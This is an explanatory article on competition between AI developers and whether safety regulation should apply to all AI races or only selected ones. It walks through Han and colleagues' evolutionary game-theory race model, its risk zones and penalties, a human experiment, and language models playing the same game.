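# Targeted versus blanket AI regulation: choosing which AI development races to regulate for safety

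## AI races and the choice between blanket and targeted rules

Competition between the companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can push them to skip safety work. To prevent this, a regulator can place the same safety duties on everyone who develops AI, or regulate only the kinds of development that worry it most. Rules hold up useful products if they are too broad and let dangerous ones through if they are too narrow. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models and experiments, but legislators have had to make it without waiting for the results.

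### The races

An AI race is a contest in which several developers try to be first to reach a goal in one domain, with a large reward for the winner. Conn (2017), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, described the reward as money, prestige and market power. Many such races are under way, although people who speak of "the AI race" usually mean the United States against China, or a handful of firms trying to build the most capable general-purpose model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China alone, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese firms also compete to make models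 cheaper to run, to get more people to adopt them, and to build them into cars, phones and robots.

Some of these contests don't fit the definition well. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the lead on standard AI tests changes hands monthly and brings no lasting advantage, and that some markets have room for many winners. This matters for safety because the pressure to hurry comes from the prize for being first, so developers have less reason to cut corners when coming second is nearly as rewarding.

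The stakes of AI races differ even more than the prizes do. Marketing firms compete to build tools that choose which advert a person sees. A tool that works badly wastes the advertiser's money, but the more serious worry is discrimination, for instance if a tool keeps job adverts away from women. Medical firms compete to build systems that read scans for signs of cancer, which can find tumours early enough to treat but can also miss them. Armed forces compete to use AI in weapons and in planning operations, where a mistake can kill people who had no part in the race.

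### Why a competitor may skip safety work

Precautions cost money and slow development. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, treat these as two separate handicaps. A careful developer pays for tests and ethical approvals that a careless one skips, and it also moves more slowly through each stage of the work. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast. It then finishes in eight months what takes a careful rival twelve. If the first to finish takes most of the reward, the careful team misses out on it despite having paid for its tests.

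Han and colleagues allow for developers who start out careful but cut corners once they see a competitor pulling ahead by doing so. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a simplified race, where participants who trailed were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has made the same argument in public. It had pledged to pause development if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes the change partly to the conduct of rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers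 with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic has obvious reasons to describe its retreat this way, but the reasoning is coherent and would apply even if everyone at the firm cared about safety as much as before.

Military planners can also put speed ahead of safety. Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War, told commanders in a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as people intend. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he listed test and evaluation among the barriers that his department now treats as operational risks.

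Competition does not always work against safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several factors that can alter the outcome, including legal liability, coordination between developers and the benefits of a reliable product. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought developers would want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident, because of the backlash. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no pledge required it to. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers do sometimes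 slow down for safety, so a regulator cannot assume that every race needs regulation.

### What enforcement can consist of

Safety enforcement is any measure by which an authority makes developers take precautions they might otherwise skip. A testing duty is one of the milder forms. The developer must assess its product and may also have to let outsiders check the results, but it still decides whether to sell. A licence is stricter because the developer must wait for permission. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares this to medicine, where laboratories routinely experiment with dangerous compounds but a drug reaches pharmacies only after safety tests. Fines apply after the fact and make carelessness expensive. A ban removes a product or practice from the race.

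Legislators can combine several measures in one law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with risk assessments, tests and audits, independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, and limits on how fast the most advanced systems improve. Enforcement can also include rewards. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares sanctions that slow careless developers with rewards that speed up careful ones.

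Most of these measures need an authority with power over the competitors. A government can fine a company, but nobody can fine the United States or China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation struggles to control a race to the bottom beyond the borders of a single state. States have to rely on agreements instead. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report one such agreement between the American and Chinese presidents in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

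### Reach and strictness

A blanket rule applies a safety duty equally to every AI race or developer, while a targeted rule applies one only to races, uses, models or developers that meet a stated test. For example, a law that requires every AI developer to have an outside auditor examine each product before sale is a blanket rule. The law would be targeted if it applied only to developers of diagnostic systems, with medical use as the test.

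In choosing between blanket and targeted rules, how many races a rule covers is a separate question from whether it is equally strict for all of them. A rule for weapons alone could treat all weapons alike, or it could be stricter for those that fire without a human decision. A rule could also cover every race and be stricter for some than for others.

Anthropic's internal safety policy shows how a law could be both blanket and targeted. The original version, as Anthropic (2026) describes it, tied safeguards to a series of "AI Safety Levels". Models at a lower level, ASL-2, needed one set of safeguards. Models that passed certain capability levels, such as enough biological skill to help somebody make a weapon, needed the stricter ASL-3 set, with stronger protection against misuse and model theft. Anthropic applied this policy to itself, so it is not a law, but a legislature could write a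 law with the same structure. The law would cover every developer, but only those whose models passed the capability levels would face the stricter requirements.

Graded rules still leave a selection problem, because someone has to decide when a model has reached the next level. Anthropic reports that its own pre-set levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. When the company could not tell whether some models close to a threshold had crossed it, it applied the stricter safeguards. A regulator would find it harder to impose those safeguards on a firm that objected.

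### Two ways to get it wrong

A regulator can err by enforcing precautions in a race that would have gone well without them, or by leaving alone a race that goes badly. These errors harm different people, which shapes the politics of choosing which races to regulate.

Needless regulation first costs developers money and delays their work. Much of the loss then falls on people who would have used the product, such as a patient whose cancer a delayed system would have caught. These people seldom know what they have lost, so they rarely complain. If the lost benefit exceeds the harm that the precautions prevent, the result is over-regulation. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay defending open development, argues that restrictions in the name of safety could also leave the most powerful models in the hands of the few groups with the resources to train them or the willingness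 to steal them. However, a needless rule may do little harm where developers would have taken the precautions anyway.

When the regulator fails to intervene in a race that goes badly, the careless developer may lose its own investment, but users and bystanders can lose much more. Careful competitors lose too, since they gave up speed and got nothing for it. The victims are often easier to find than the victims of delay. A missed tumour eventually shows. (Not always: a person who never saw a job advert does not know that an algorithm withheld it.)

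A compulsory year of testing would have different effects in the marketing, military and medical diagnosis races. In marketing, the public would wait a year for slightly better adverts and the tests might catch some discrimination, so neither too much testing nor too little looks catastrophic. In the military race, both errors carry large risks, but for different people. Civilians near the fighting bear the risk of an untested weapon, while the country that tests bears the risk of facing an enemy that did not. In diagnosis, both errors can harm patients, because too much testing delays the system that would have found their cancer and too little gives them one that misses it. Regulators therefore can't decide how much diagnostic testing to require by choosing whose side to take.

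Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a similar problem of timing, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

### The question as it stood in 2021, and the case for each answer

In March 2021, the computer scientists The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts discussed the problem in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They drew on research they had done with Francisco C. Santos. They said there are hundreds of AI races, and they wanted to find out which ones governments should regulate for safety and which they should leave unregulated to avoid stifling innovation. They listed discrimination and autonomous weapons among AI's harms, and better cancer diagnosis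 and climate modelling among its benefits.

Their simulations of AI races favoured targeted regulation. They wrote that a single rule for all races would lead to some outcomes that are "far from ideal", and that regulators should give priority to the races that will end soonest. They also acknowledged that governing bodies find it difficult to know which races will end in harmful AI and which in beneficial AI, as the European Union had conceded in a policy paper.

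Targeted rules require a regulator to tell the races apart, which has become harder. Bengio and colleagues describe general-purpose systems that perform many kinds of tasks and that developers frequently adapt to particular fields. The same model could write adverts, summarise a patient's scans and help plan an attack. A regulator who wants to restrict attack planning but leave advertising alone may find the same product in both races.

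The case for blanket rules rests mainly on certainty and equal treatment. Under a blanket rule, developers know their duties before they start and gain nothing by arguing that their product belongs in a more lightly regulated category. The regulator does not have to guess which race will turn out badly. A powerful firm would also find it harder to persuade legislators to burden its rivals and spare itself. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, accepts that many people in the debate hold their safety views sincerely, but notes that the large American laboratories are commercially vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Rules that single out certain developers give firms with such commercial interests something to lobby for.

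Supporters of blanket rules sometimes point out, correctly, that nobody loses a race by taking precautions if everybody has to take them. A targeted rule can have the same effect, because it only needs to bind all the rivals within one race. The maker of a diagnostic system competes with other makers of diagnostic systems, so a careless advertising firm does not put it at a disadvantage. The argument for blanket rules is stronger where races overlap, as they do when general-purpose models enter several at once.

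The case for targeted rules is that they preserve benefits a blanket rule would sacrifice without improving safety. A blanket rule is equally strict for every race. If it is strict enough to restrain the makers of autonomous weapons, it will also burden everyone working on climate models, and relaxing it enough to spare the modellers would leave the weapons makers almost unrestrained. This compromise gets worse the more the races differ, and the rule can end up too strict for some races and too lenient for others.

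Targeting avoids the compromise only if the regulator picks the right races, so it needs criteria that it can apply while a race is still running. Possible criteria include the risk of disaster, the expected length of the race, the harm to outsiders, the product's intended use, the model's capability and the developer's identity, but these do not all select the same races.

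## Three kinds of race, and what a uniform penalty does in each

In the race model that Han and colleagues published in 2020, safety rules make developers better off only when the risk is intermediate. Very risky races need no enforcement because developers there learn to be careful anyway, and enforcement in low-risk races makes developers worse off. So the need for rules does not rise steadily with risk in this model, though a regulator might expect it to. The boundaries between the three cases follow from a few lines of algebra, so readers can see exactly which assumptions produce them.

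### The race, round by round

Two developers compete to reach a goal W steps away. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, at a cost c, or skips them. A safe developer advances one step per round. An unsafe developer advances s steps, where s is greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds.

In each round, the two developers share an income b from products already on the market, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize B, or the two split it if they finish together. In their main example, Han and colleagues set b at 4, c at 1, B at 10,000 and W at 100, with a speed advantage of 1.5. The units are arbitrary, but spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, or 25 times the product income. The results change in longer races, where product income outweighs the prize.

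A developer that skips precautions in every round runs a setback risk, p_r, the probability of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The risk is half as large for a developer that skips them half the time, and zero for one that never does. The payoffs do not include harm to people outside the race.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies for developers: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer takes precautions in the first round, then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

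Conditional safety doesn't deter corner-cutting in a race for a large prize. The conditional developer falls behind in the first round, and when it starts cutting corners too, it only matches its rival's speed. It never catches up, so it loses the whole prize. Similar strategies often sustain cooperation in other repeated games, because a cheat gains once and then loses out in every later round. Han and colleagues found that conditional safety spreads under the same conditions as unconditional safety in races for a large prize, so the derivation below omits it.

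### How a strategy spreads

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well, rather than reasoning their way to the best move as in classical game theory. They simulate a population of 100 developers who race one another in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average income with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where f_A is its own income, f_B is the other's, and β sets how strongly income guides the choice. When β is zero, the probability is 50% whatever the incomes. When β is 0.1, a developer copies a rival that earns 10 more per round about 73% of the time, and one that earns 10 less about 27% of the time.

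Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. In the model, these experiments are so rare that the whole population settles on one strategy before the next experiment. The outcome then depends on how easily a strategy tried by one developer can spread to all the others. If carelessness takes over a careful population more easily than the reverse, the population will spend most of its time careless.

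A strategy that comes out ahead in this comparison is "risk-dominant". For a large population there is a simple test. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more than the alternative, on average, against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. (The "risk" in the name is the uncertainty about what the opponent will do, and has nothing to do with accidents.)

### The two boundaries

When the prize is large enough, b and c hardly matter and the race reduces to four payoffs. The table gives a developer's expected income per round, scaled so that two safe developers racing each other earn 1 each.

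| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize. If only one developer is safe, its unsafe rival finishes first and takes the whole prize. Finishing s times sooner also raises the unsafe developer's income per round by a factor of s, but it keeps its gains only with probability 1 − p_r. Two unsafe developers split the prize and run the same risk.

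To find out which conduct is better for developers as a group, compare a population in which everyone is safe with one in which everyone is unsafe. Safety is better when

1 > s(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which conduct spreads, apply the test for risk dominance by adding up each row of the table. Safety spreads when

1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

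The 3 arises because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe rival, which adds up to three halves. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. If we put b and c back in, using the values from the main example and assuming no one detects unsafe work, the boundaries move only to about 0.34 and 0.775.

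What Han and colleagues call the compliance zone covers risks above 0.78, which are so high that developers do better by taking precautions and end up taking them. The dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78. Developers there would all earn more if they all took precautions, yet skipping them spreads. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, developers end up skipping precautions and earn the most as a group by doing so.

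The dilemma arises, for example, when the setback risk is 0.6. A developer facing a safe rival then earns 1 by being safe and 1.2 by being unsafe. If the rival is unsafe, the developer earns nothing by being safe and 0.6 by being unsafe. Being unsafe earns more either way, so both developers choose it and earn 0.6 each, although each would have earned 1 if both had been safe.

The zones also depend on how much time precautions take, and making safety work quicker does not always remove the need for regulation. If better testing tools cut the speed advantage from 1.5 to 1.1, the boundaries of the dilemma zone fall to 0.09 and 0.70. A race with a risk of 0.75 leaves the zone and no longer needs a rule. But a race with a risk of 0.2 enters it, because developers as a group now gain too little from speed to justify the danger, while each can still win the entire prize by finishing slightly ahead.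 The dilemma zone has a width of 2/(3s), where s is the speed advantage, so it is widest when that advantage is small. Faster precautions therefore narrow the innovation zone, but developers are still tempted to skip them.

### What forced safety costs or saves

A rule that makes everyone take precautions brings developers' income to 1 in every race, because that is what they earn when all of them are safe. They gain from the rule only if they would have earned less than 1 without it. The figures below again use a speed advantage of 1.5.

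| Setback risk | Zone | Income if all are unsafe | Conduct without a rule | Effect of forced safety on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Innovation | 1.35 | Unsafe | Falls from 1.35 to 1 |
| 0.6 | Dilemma | 0.60 | Unsafe | Rises from 0.60 to 1 |
| 0.9 | Compliance | 0.15 | Safe | Stays at 1 |

Forcing developers to act safely lowers their income by about a quarter in the low-risk race but raises it by two thirds in the race with a risk of 0.6.

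These numbers illustrate the case for targeted regulation. Suppose a regulator oversees three races of equal size, one from each row. With no rule, developers earn 1.35, 0.60 and 1, or 2.95 in total. A blanket rule raises the total only to 3, because the gain in the dilemma zone barely exceeds the loss in the innovation zone. A rule that applies only to the race with a risk of 0.6 raises it to 3.35. But if the regulator misjudges the risks and targets the race with a risk of 0.1, the total falls to 2.60, which is worse than leaving all three alone. The blanket rule's advantage depends on the mix of races, and with two dilemma races for every innovation race, it would be clearly better than no rule.

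The low-risk result depends on measuring income per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones, but they reach it in 67 rounds instead of 100, so they earn more per round. This measure makes sense if finishing earlier has value, for example because the team can move on to another project. If income were counted over the whole race instead, an unsafe pair with a risk of 0.1 would expect nine tenths of the prize, while a safe pair would get all of it, and the innovation zone would almost vanish. A regulator who uses the model to justify leaving a race alone therefore needs a reason to think that speed is valuable in that race beyond its value to the winner.

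In the high-risk compliance zone, careful conduct spreads more easily than careless conduct, but not from every starting point. With a risk of 0.9, a single careful developer in a careless population still loses every race and earns less than its rivals. Under the model's payoffs, being careful becomes the better choice only once about 18% of developers are careful. The simulated population gets past this point by chance, through random copying, which may take a long time. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that encouragement could still help in the compliance and innovation zones if developers are unsure which conduct earns more and are slow to imitate success. A real industry that began with careless habits might need a push towards safety even at risks where the model predicts that it would not need a permanent rule.

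### More competitors, and better-connected ones

Most AI races have more than two competitors. With N competitors, the lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, because adding competitors shrinks each one's share of the prize by the same factor whether everyone is safe or everyone is unsafe. The upper boundary rises to 1 − 1/(N H_N s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N.

The sum arises because an unsafe developer's share of the prize depends on how many others are unsafe. It takes the whole prize if it is the only unsafe developer, half if there is one other, and so on down to 1/N if all are unsafe. A safe developer gets a share only if all N are safe, and that share is 1/N. For two developers, N H_N is 2 × 1.5 = 3, which gives the earlier formula.

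For five competitors, H_N is about 2.28, and with a speed advantage of 1.5 the upper boundary is about 0.94. For ten competitors, the boundary is about 0.98. Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone until the compliance zone nearly disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer who cuts corners and wins. A race with a setback risk of 0.9 would be safe without regulation if it had two competitors, but not if it had five. Leaving the larger race unregulated would do serious harm, since developers who all cut corners would earn only 0.15 of what they could have earned. The number of serious competitors is useful to a regulator because it is easier to observe than the risk, but it can't separate the dilemma zone from the innovation zone.

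Economists have reached compatible results with different models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, even when total resources stay fixed. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance and would both suffer in a disaster. The firms raced indefinitely when the risk was low but did not race when it was high. In this model, sufficiently high risk restrains competitors even without Han and colleagues' assumption that only the careless developer suffers.

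These developers are all equally well connected, but real ones are not. A large technology company competes in dozens of markets and is watched by many other firms, while a start-up may have two or three rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the same race on networks in which developers compete with and copy only their neighbours. On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, almost nothing changed. On networks with a few highly connected hubs and many poorly connected developers, unsafe conduct became less common at almost every level of risk. The dilemma zone shrank in prize-dominated races but did not disappear.

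Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the most connected developers (the hubs) permanently safe, regardless of the effect on their income. With a setback risk of 0.5, in the dilemma zone, a small number of these hubs moved much of the network towards safety. With a risk of 0.1, in the innovation zone, the same intervention reduced risk-taking far more gradually. Binding only the hubs would therefore suit a regulator who can't tell the two zones apart, since it would do much of the good of a blanket rule and less of the damage. However, the effect relies on hubs earning more than other developers, which leads others to copy them. Hubs earn more because the simulations measure a developer's success as its total income from all its races. When the researchers divided each developer's income by its number of connections, the results were nearly the same as without the network.

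### Penalties and rewards

The analysis so far assumes that the rule makes everyone safe. Actual enforcement works by changing incentives, and in this model its effect depends heavily on which incentive it changes. Han and colleagues give unsafe developers a chance of exposure in each round, which costs them that round's income from products. In the main example, an unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 2.4 per round from its products and the equivalent of 150 from the prize, before allowing for a setback. Losing the 2.4 would matter little to it. Results for prize-dominated races stayed the same even when exposure also cost the developer its product income in later rounds. A fine on current sales would fail for the same reason. To change conduct, a penalty has to slow the developer down or put the prize at risk.

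The team's next study, published in PLOS ONE in 2021, therefore compared penalties and rewards that act on speed. Han and colleagues added two kinds of careful developer to the population. A punisher always takes precautions, and when its rival skips them, it gives up some of its own speed to slow the rival in the next round. A rewarder also always takes precautions, but it gives up some of its own speed to speed up a rival that has been careful. The researchers suggest that, in practice, a company can punish a careless competitor by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate, and can reward a careful one by sharing staff or knowledge.

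They added punishers or rewarders to a population of 100 that also included always-safe and always-unsafe developers, and let strategies spread or die out through imitation. They repeated this for each zone with a speed advantage of 1.5, varying how much the intervention slowed the developer using it and how much it slowed or sped up the target. Like a uniform penalty, the punishers respond to every unsafe act in the same way, however low the risk. But there is no outside authority, and the enforcers lose ground in the race, whereas a government agency that fined or delayed a careless firm would not slow down the careful ones.

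In the compliance zone, penalties made no difference to safety, since carelessness had already died out. In the dilemma zone they helped, especially when a punisher could slow its rival a lot without losing much speed itself. Even inefficient penalties could work if they were severe. If a punisher loses as much speed as it takes away, and this is enough to stop both developers completely, punishing is risk-dominant over carelessness throughout the dilemma zone. A punisher and a careless developer never finish when they meet, but punishers race normally among themselves and so do better overall. If the penalty takes away only three quarters of the unsafe developer's speed, carelessness keeps the advantage up to a risk of about 0.56 under the paper's formula, compared with 0.78 without punishment.

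Penalties also left the dilemma zone less stable than a legal duty might. When every developer is safe, punishers have no one to punish and earn the same as other safe developers. Their number can then drift down until unsafe development is profitable again. Han and colleagues observed this cycle in their simulations, from safe developers to unsafe ones and then to punishers.

Efficient penalties did damage in the innovation zone. Suppose a careful developer gives up 0.1 of its speed to punish an unsafe rival, which loses 1.0. The careful developer then moves at 0.9 and the rival at 0.5, so the careful developer wins the race and others copy it. With a setback risk of 0.1, the population's income is then 1 instead of 1.35. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. More effective penalties make the damage more likely, so a regulator could not avoid it by enforcing a blanket rule better.

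*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) draws the same conclusion about unconditional sanctions, and contrasts them with sanctions for developers who break a voluntary commitment. In both works, "over-regulation" means a loss to the developers, because the model counts only their income.

Rewards could improve on ordinary safe conduct only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. In one case, the giver lost 1.5 and the recipient gained 3.0. By the paper's formula, this lowers the risk at which safe developers can displace unsafe ones from 0.78 to 0.44. Rewarders displaced unsafe developers but never became common themselves. Ordinary safe developers could accept their help without giving any, and so displaced them in turn.

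In the dilemma zone, penalties reduced unsafe conduct at least as well as rewards did, except when a reward greatly lowered the giver's payoff but raised the recipient's by much more. In the innovation zone, rewards did not cause over-regulation, because careless developers kept replacing the safe ones that the rewards had helped, leaving no lasting effect on conduct. When punishers and rewarders were both present, the punishers prevailed and the results looked like those for penalties alone.

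Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Their results support this recommendation if the main concern is over-regulation. A regulator more worried about failing to restrain a dangerous race would have less reason to prefer rewards, because they achieved less than penalties in most of the cases where safety was worth enforcing.

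### Assumptions that move the boundaries

The numbers 0.33 and 0.78 come from a simplified race, and some of the simplifications affect which races a regulator would pick. The developers have equal resources and can go faster only by cutting corners, whereas real developers also gain speed from money, talent and computing power. Suppose one developer is rich enough to move twice as fast as its rival when both are careful. It advances two steps per round, while the rival manages only 1.5 even without precautions, so the leader can be safe and still win. It would skip precautions only if the risk were below 0.33, where doing so is beneficial in the model anyway. The dilemma therefore arises in close races, which a regulator that looked only at risk would miss. The 2021 study does note that rich and poor teams would move at different speeds.

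Safe developers also never fail in the model, although careful laboratories can have accidents. If a developer that took every precaution still had a 10% chance of losing everything, the boundaries at a speed advantage of 1.5 would rise to 0.40 and 0.80. Some races in the dilemma zone would move into the innovation zone, because precautions would protect less. The case for regulation therefore depends on how much precautions reduce the risk, and a dangerous technology may have few that work.

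In the model, the prize is all or nothing, and a careful developer who loses to a careless one gets none of it even if the winner then has a disaster. In practice, customers might turn to the careful competitor. If that competitor inherited the whole prize whenever the winner had a disaster, the upper boundary would fall from 0.78 to about 0.54. Guaranteeing second place a quarter of the prize would lower it to 0.60. Either change would shrink the dilemma zone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the focus on winner-takes-all races a general weakness of existing models and notes that laboratories can also cooperate, for instance by sharing safety benchmarks or agreeing to spread exceptional profits more widely.

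In the model, the length of the race does not change when something goes wrong. Han and colleagues note that exposed carelessness or a loss of public trust in AI could push the goal further away. Either would reduce the advantage of speed that the innovation zone depends on. They also treat every goal as the product of a single race, whereas a system with broad abilities would probably combine the results of several, with different risks and numbers of competitors. Regulators would then have to decide which races to slow down, and a rule for one could delay the rest.

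## Whether competitors behave as the race model says

The payoffs in the race model show at which levels of risk developers as a group are better off taking precautions. The model also predicts how developers will behave at each level of risk when nobody forces them to be careful. A regulator who leaves the riskiest races alone, expecting developers there to learn caution by themselves, is relying on that prediction. Researchers have run the race with people and with language models, and the safety policies of real developers also provide evidence.

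### A race between paid participants

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report the human test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each person to play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played one race each.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Players also earned a small income each round, in points worth two pence each.

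| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and tied players took 50 each. The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose it. Losers kept their income and faced no setback risk.

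In the 90% group, two players who were always safe could expect about 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect fewer than 7.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would choose safety more often at 90% risk than at 60%. But from the second round on, the average participant chose unsafe development about equally often, 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% at 90%. The sample was too small to detect a slight effect, and the published figures are consistent with a difference of up to about six points in either direction. They rule out anything close to the change that theory predicts. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report that unsafe choices fall from 98.0% to 1.9% between those two risk levels in an evolutionary model of this game at its standard settings.

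Participants' willingness to take risks did not predict whether they developed unsafely either. The experiment measured it before the race by having them pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. This group chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time, significantly more than the others in a simple comparison. But 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other traits and accounted for paired players influencing each other. Low risk may have made people somewhat less careful, but the evidence is weak.

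### Why the 0.78 boundary does not carry over

The experiment used a speed advantage of 1.5, at which the compliance zone in the original model starts at a risk of 0.78. The experiment's game differs from the model's in ways that change this threshold, so the lack of a difference between the 60% and 90% groups does not necessarily refute the model, even though the groups lie on opposite sides of 0.78.

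In the original race, an unsafe developer reaches the goal sooner and so collects the prize sooner. The experimental race stopped at a random moment, so speed helped a player to win but did not bring the prize forward. To find the new boundary, we can repeat the test for risk dominance with the experiment's payoffs. An always-safe player expects 59 points against a safe rival and 5.4 against an unsafe one. An always-unsafe player expects 121.6 and 68, before allowing for a setback. Safety comes out ahead when

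59 + 5.4 > (121.6 + 68)(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 0.66.

The races were also short. The prize was worth about 11 points per round, less than three times the players' shared income, compared with 25 times that income in the original example. Partly as a result, the lower boundary, above which safety is better for the pair, is about 13%. The three groups still fall in three different zones, although 10% and 60% are both close to a boundary.

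A more awkward difference is that only winners could suffer a setback, whereas a real company that released a dangerous product would face the consequences even if it came second. Suppose a player starts safe, falls half a step behind an unsafe rival, and expects the rival to stay unsafe. By copying the rival from then on, the player earns 2 points a round instead of 0.6 and risks nothing as long as it stays behind. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that at 90% a player benefits from starting safe and then copying, because losing on purpose is better than winning and facing the risk. Some of the unsafe choices at 90% may therefore have been prudent.

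Participants also had no chance to learn. They played once, had no earlier results to copy, and found out whether they had suffered a setback only when the race was over, whereas the model predicts where a population settles after a long period of imitation. With practice they might have become more careful at 90%. But developers of a new and dangerous technology may not get much practice either, in which case a first attempt could predict their behavior better than a long-run average.

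The model comes close to the data only when income has very little effect on players' choices. At the best-fitting setting, a player comparing two strategies has only a 52.5% chance of adopting the one that earns 10 points more. Risk therefore also has little effect, since it influences players' choices only by changing their income.

These results weaken the case for exempting races in the compliance zone. That case assumes that developers become careful, but more than half of the choices at 90% were unsafe. The lower boundary is more reliable because it compares what developers would earn and does not depend on how they behave. A regulator who accepted the model's payoffs but doubted its predictions could use the lower boundary alone and regulate every race above it, however high the risk.

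### What unsafe choices did follow

After finding no effect of risk, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high when the rival had just made one. The link was less than half as strong, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in their preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more careless than others throughout. Some of what looks like move-by-move copying may therefore come from pairs who settled early into a shared habit.

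The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the one further behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and disappeared when the analysis left out players' first moves. But among players who had just been unsafe, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to stay unsafe. The paper attributes trailing players' behaviour to fear of falling behind. Money could explain it equally well, since a player who expected to lose could take the higher income without risking a setback.

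These patterns don't establish a cause, as the authors acknowledge, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. An experiment could settle this by pairing people with a computer that follows a fixed script. If people do respond more to their rivals than to the risk, a regulator could gain a lot by making precautions visible to competitors, so that nobody cuts corners because they wrongly suspect others already have.

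### Language models in the same race

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices, rounded to the nearest whole number, for the five models with published figures at each maximum risk. The figures for people exclude the first round.

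| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, standard settings | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

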